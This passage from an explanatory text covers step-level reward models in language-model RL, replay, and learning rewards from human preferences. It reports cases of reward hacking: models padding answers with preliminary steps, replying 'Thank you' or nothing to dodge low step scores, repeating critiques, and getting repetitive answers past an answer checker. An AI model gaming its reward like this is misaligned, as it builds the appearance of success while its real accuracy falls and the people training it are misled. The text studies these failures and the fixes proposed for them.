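The prover has to be a different model. The policy-gradient update already credits a step with its effect on the trained model's own chance of success, so paying for that effect again only makes the update larger. A very strong prover is no better, because it can rescue almost any solution. Suppose the trained model would succeed 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one, and the prover is the same model with several attempts:

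| Attempts | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Provers with four attempts did best when Setlur and colleagues used the scores to search for solutions. In training, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the larger model.

To achieve this success, the method gives up the theorem's guarantee. If each step's credit included all later progress, the prover's estimates would cancel, leaving only a baseline and extra reward for a correct answer. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress. A good step in a failed answer can then earn credit, which helps the model explore, but a step that helps only the prover can earn credit too. Their analysis suggests that the method works when the prover clearly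 distinguishes between the model's steps and doesn't rank them too differently from how the model would.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, investigated why process reward models had done badly in training. They note that DeepSeek listed these models among its unsuccessful attempts when it described R1. They used a scorer trained on human judgements of individual reasoning steps. When they summed its scores, training collapsed at step 25. The model wrote preliminary thoughts, which scored well, and didn't go on to solve the problem. By step 80 its average over five maths tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Since this scorer was trained on human judgements, predicting the final answer can't be the only source of the trouble.

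They then credited each step with the lowest score from that step onwards, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. Ten steps scored at 0.9 add up to 9 when summed but get 0.9 under this rule, so padding no longer increases the reward. Average accuracy rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. On one of the tests, the model reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps.

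But a model can still avoid a low score by not attempting the difficult step. At training step 270, the model began replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The scorer rated these replies highly because it judged each step without information about whether another would follow. The 49.3% comes from the best saved copy of the model, so it doesn't reflect this later failure.

Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3% and kept training stable. But training still collapsed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores for another model. The collapse came at step 365, just after long, repetitive answers began to pass the answer checker.

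### More patches in 2026

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same problem in a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for matching what people had written. At first the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked for longer, but eventually the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the model was repeating identical critiques. To fix this, the researchers told the scorer to check for repetition first.

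*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeat early steps to collect partial credit. In its maths example, the correct answer earns 1 regardless of the step scores, and a known near miss earns 0.6. A model loses 0.3 for circular reasoning if it doesn't reach the correct answer. This scoring limits what a model can earn by repeating steps, but the designer has to know the correct answer and the likely near miss in advance.

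The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each step's reward is the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. A step rated 0.98 gets −0.02, and one rated 0.5 gets −0.69. Since no step can get more than 0, padding an answer with extra steps can't raise its total, but an answer with no steps would get 0, the highest possible total. The textbook also warns that a scorer may reward steps that only look valid, so that the model learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

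According to *SHAPE* (2026), many researchers have moved from learned scorers to step rewards based on fixed rules, because learned scorers need expensive labels and are easy to exploit. *SHAPE* proposes a potential-based bonus whose discount factor depends on length. The original theorem uses the same discount factor for the bonus and the true reward, so its guarantee doesn't automatically apply to this bonus. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats the finding that summing scores is a main cause of the trouble, and warns that each extra reward term gives the model something new to exploit.

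Step scores can evidently speed up training, but the successful versions still checked some final answers, so step scores have not removed the need for the true reward.

### Replaying old situations

Changing how a program earns reward does not update values that became outdated when the world changed. Replay can update them for places the learner has not revisited. Suppose cue B's value has fallen to 0.1, while A, which the learner hasn't seen since, still has a value of 1. Each time the learner replays the remembered step from A to B, A's value moves a tenth of the way to 0.1. It falls below 0.5 on the eighth replay.

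The learner can still choose by look-up, but the extra calculation may be large. If 1,000 situations lead directly to B, replaying each one eight times takes 8,000 updates per change. If changes come 70 decisions apart, that is more than 100 updates per decision. The learner can make fewer updates by replaying only the situations it is likely to meet again, but it then has to guess which those are.

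Replay also spreads the learner's beliefs whether or not they are correct. If somebody removes the food while the learner is away, B's value stays at 1 and replay leaves A's unchanged. If A no longer leads to B, replaying the old step keeps giving A a value it shouldn't have. Old rewards cause similar errors, which is why the programs in the LoCA tests needed a buffer that discarded outdated local samples.

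### Remembering which outcome follows

A learner can respond at once to a change in an outcome's worth if it stores what each predictor leads to instead of a single value. For each predictor s and outcome i, it stores Mᵢ(s), the amount of that outcome it expects. When it needs a value, it calculates

V(s) = Σ Mᵢ(s) × wᵢ

where wᵢ is the outcome's current worth. The learner can learn these amounts by TD, counting grapes or pellets instead of reward, so it can still pool data from different routes. If a chimpanzee goes off grapes, their worth falls to 0, and so does the value of every chip, lever or corridor that leads only to grapes. The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever may have used something similar.

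Each choice takes more work than a look-up but much less than a full search. With 100 outcomes and four options, the learner needs 400 multiplications, while a full eight-step search covers 65,536 paths. The learner also needs 100 times as much storage as it would for look-up, and it has to separate the outcomes before it is clear which one will change.

These predictions don't help when the vending machine stops accepting chips, because the learner still expects grapes until it finds out otherwise. They also reflect how the learner used to behave. Suppose a corridor leads to a junction with sugar on the left, worth 1, and water on the right, worth 0.5. A rat that always went left predicts that the corridor leads to sugar and not to water. If the rat stops wanting sugar, the corridor's value drops from 1 to 0, when it should drop only to 0.5 because the rat could turn right and get water.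 A rat that now avoids the corridor may never correct this error.

### Separating people's ends from their means

A program can also acquire proxy goals from the people who train it. Developers often ask people to choose between two short clips of behaviour, then fit a reward function that would explain their choices. The standard method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips, but they also consider what is likely to happen next. For example, someone judging clips of chess may prefer the one in which a player captures the queen because this makes winning more likely. The fitted function may then reward capturing queens for its own sake. In that case, the person's stored value becomes the program's primary reward, and the program won't unlearn it when a captured queen fails to bring a win.

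*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. Its example has a waiting state, a means with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the program has to wait again. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

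If the learned reward function gives the means +1 instead of −1, the cycle seems to earn 21, or 0.21 per step, while staying at the means seems to earn 1 per step. The program therefore stays there and loses 1 of true reward at every step, the worst result possible. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for the means would have the same effect.

They also prove that if a person chooses between single moves from the same state, and the choices reflect expected future reward, the standard method learns the person's value function as the reward function, apart from a constant. These theorems depend on simple assumptions, but a real case in the game Montezuma's Revenge looks similar. A program trained on learned rewards had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and it stayed at the top of the ladder. In both cases, the program could return to the means easily but not to the goal.

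Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose learning two functions together, so that the score for a clip is

Σ r(s, a) + V(last state)

The rewards r represent the person's ends, and V represents what the person expects to happen after the clip. Choices between clips can separate the two. If two clips finish in the same place but only one includes picking up and dropping a key, V is the same for both, so a preference for the clip with the key must come from r. A person who wants keys only for opening chests would have no preference between these clips.

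Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5×5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 choices, or about 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It needed even more when the simulated person's expectations about the future had more influence on the choices. Learning was faster when the clips being compared ended in the same place, because V cancelled out.

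Few people would make 15,000 choices about such a small grid, and real people may not choose according to this formula. Marklund and colleagues themselves think that perfectly separating ends from means may be too difficult. Another approach is to treat choices as judgements of progress, which leaves the best policy unchanged if the judgements are exact. However, Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which programs did poorly when the learned judgements were approximate. This approach also requires the person to be right about how the environment works.

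Even with perfect separation, the program would lose the frequent rewards for intermediate steps that make learning faster. It could recover some of that speed by using the person's V as the potential in Ng and colleagues' formula. A mistaken belief about walls might then slow the robot's learning, but it would not change the best policy.
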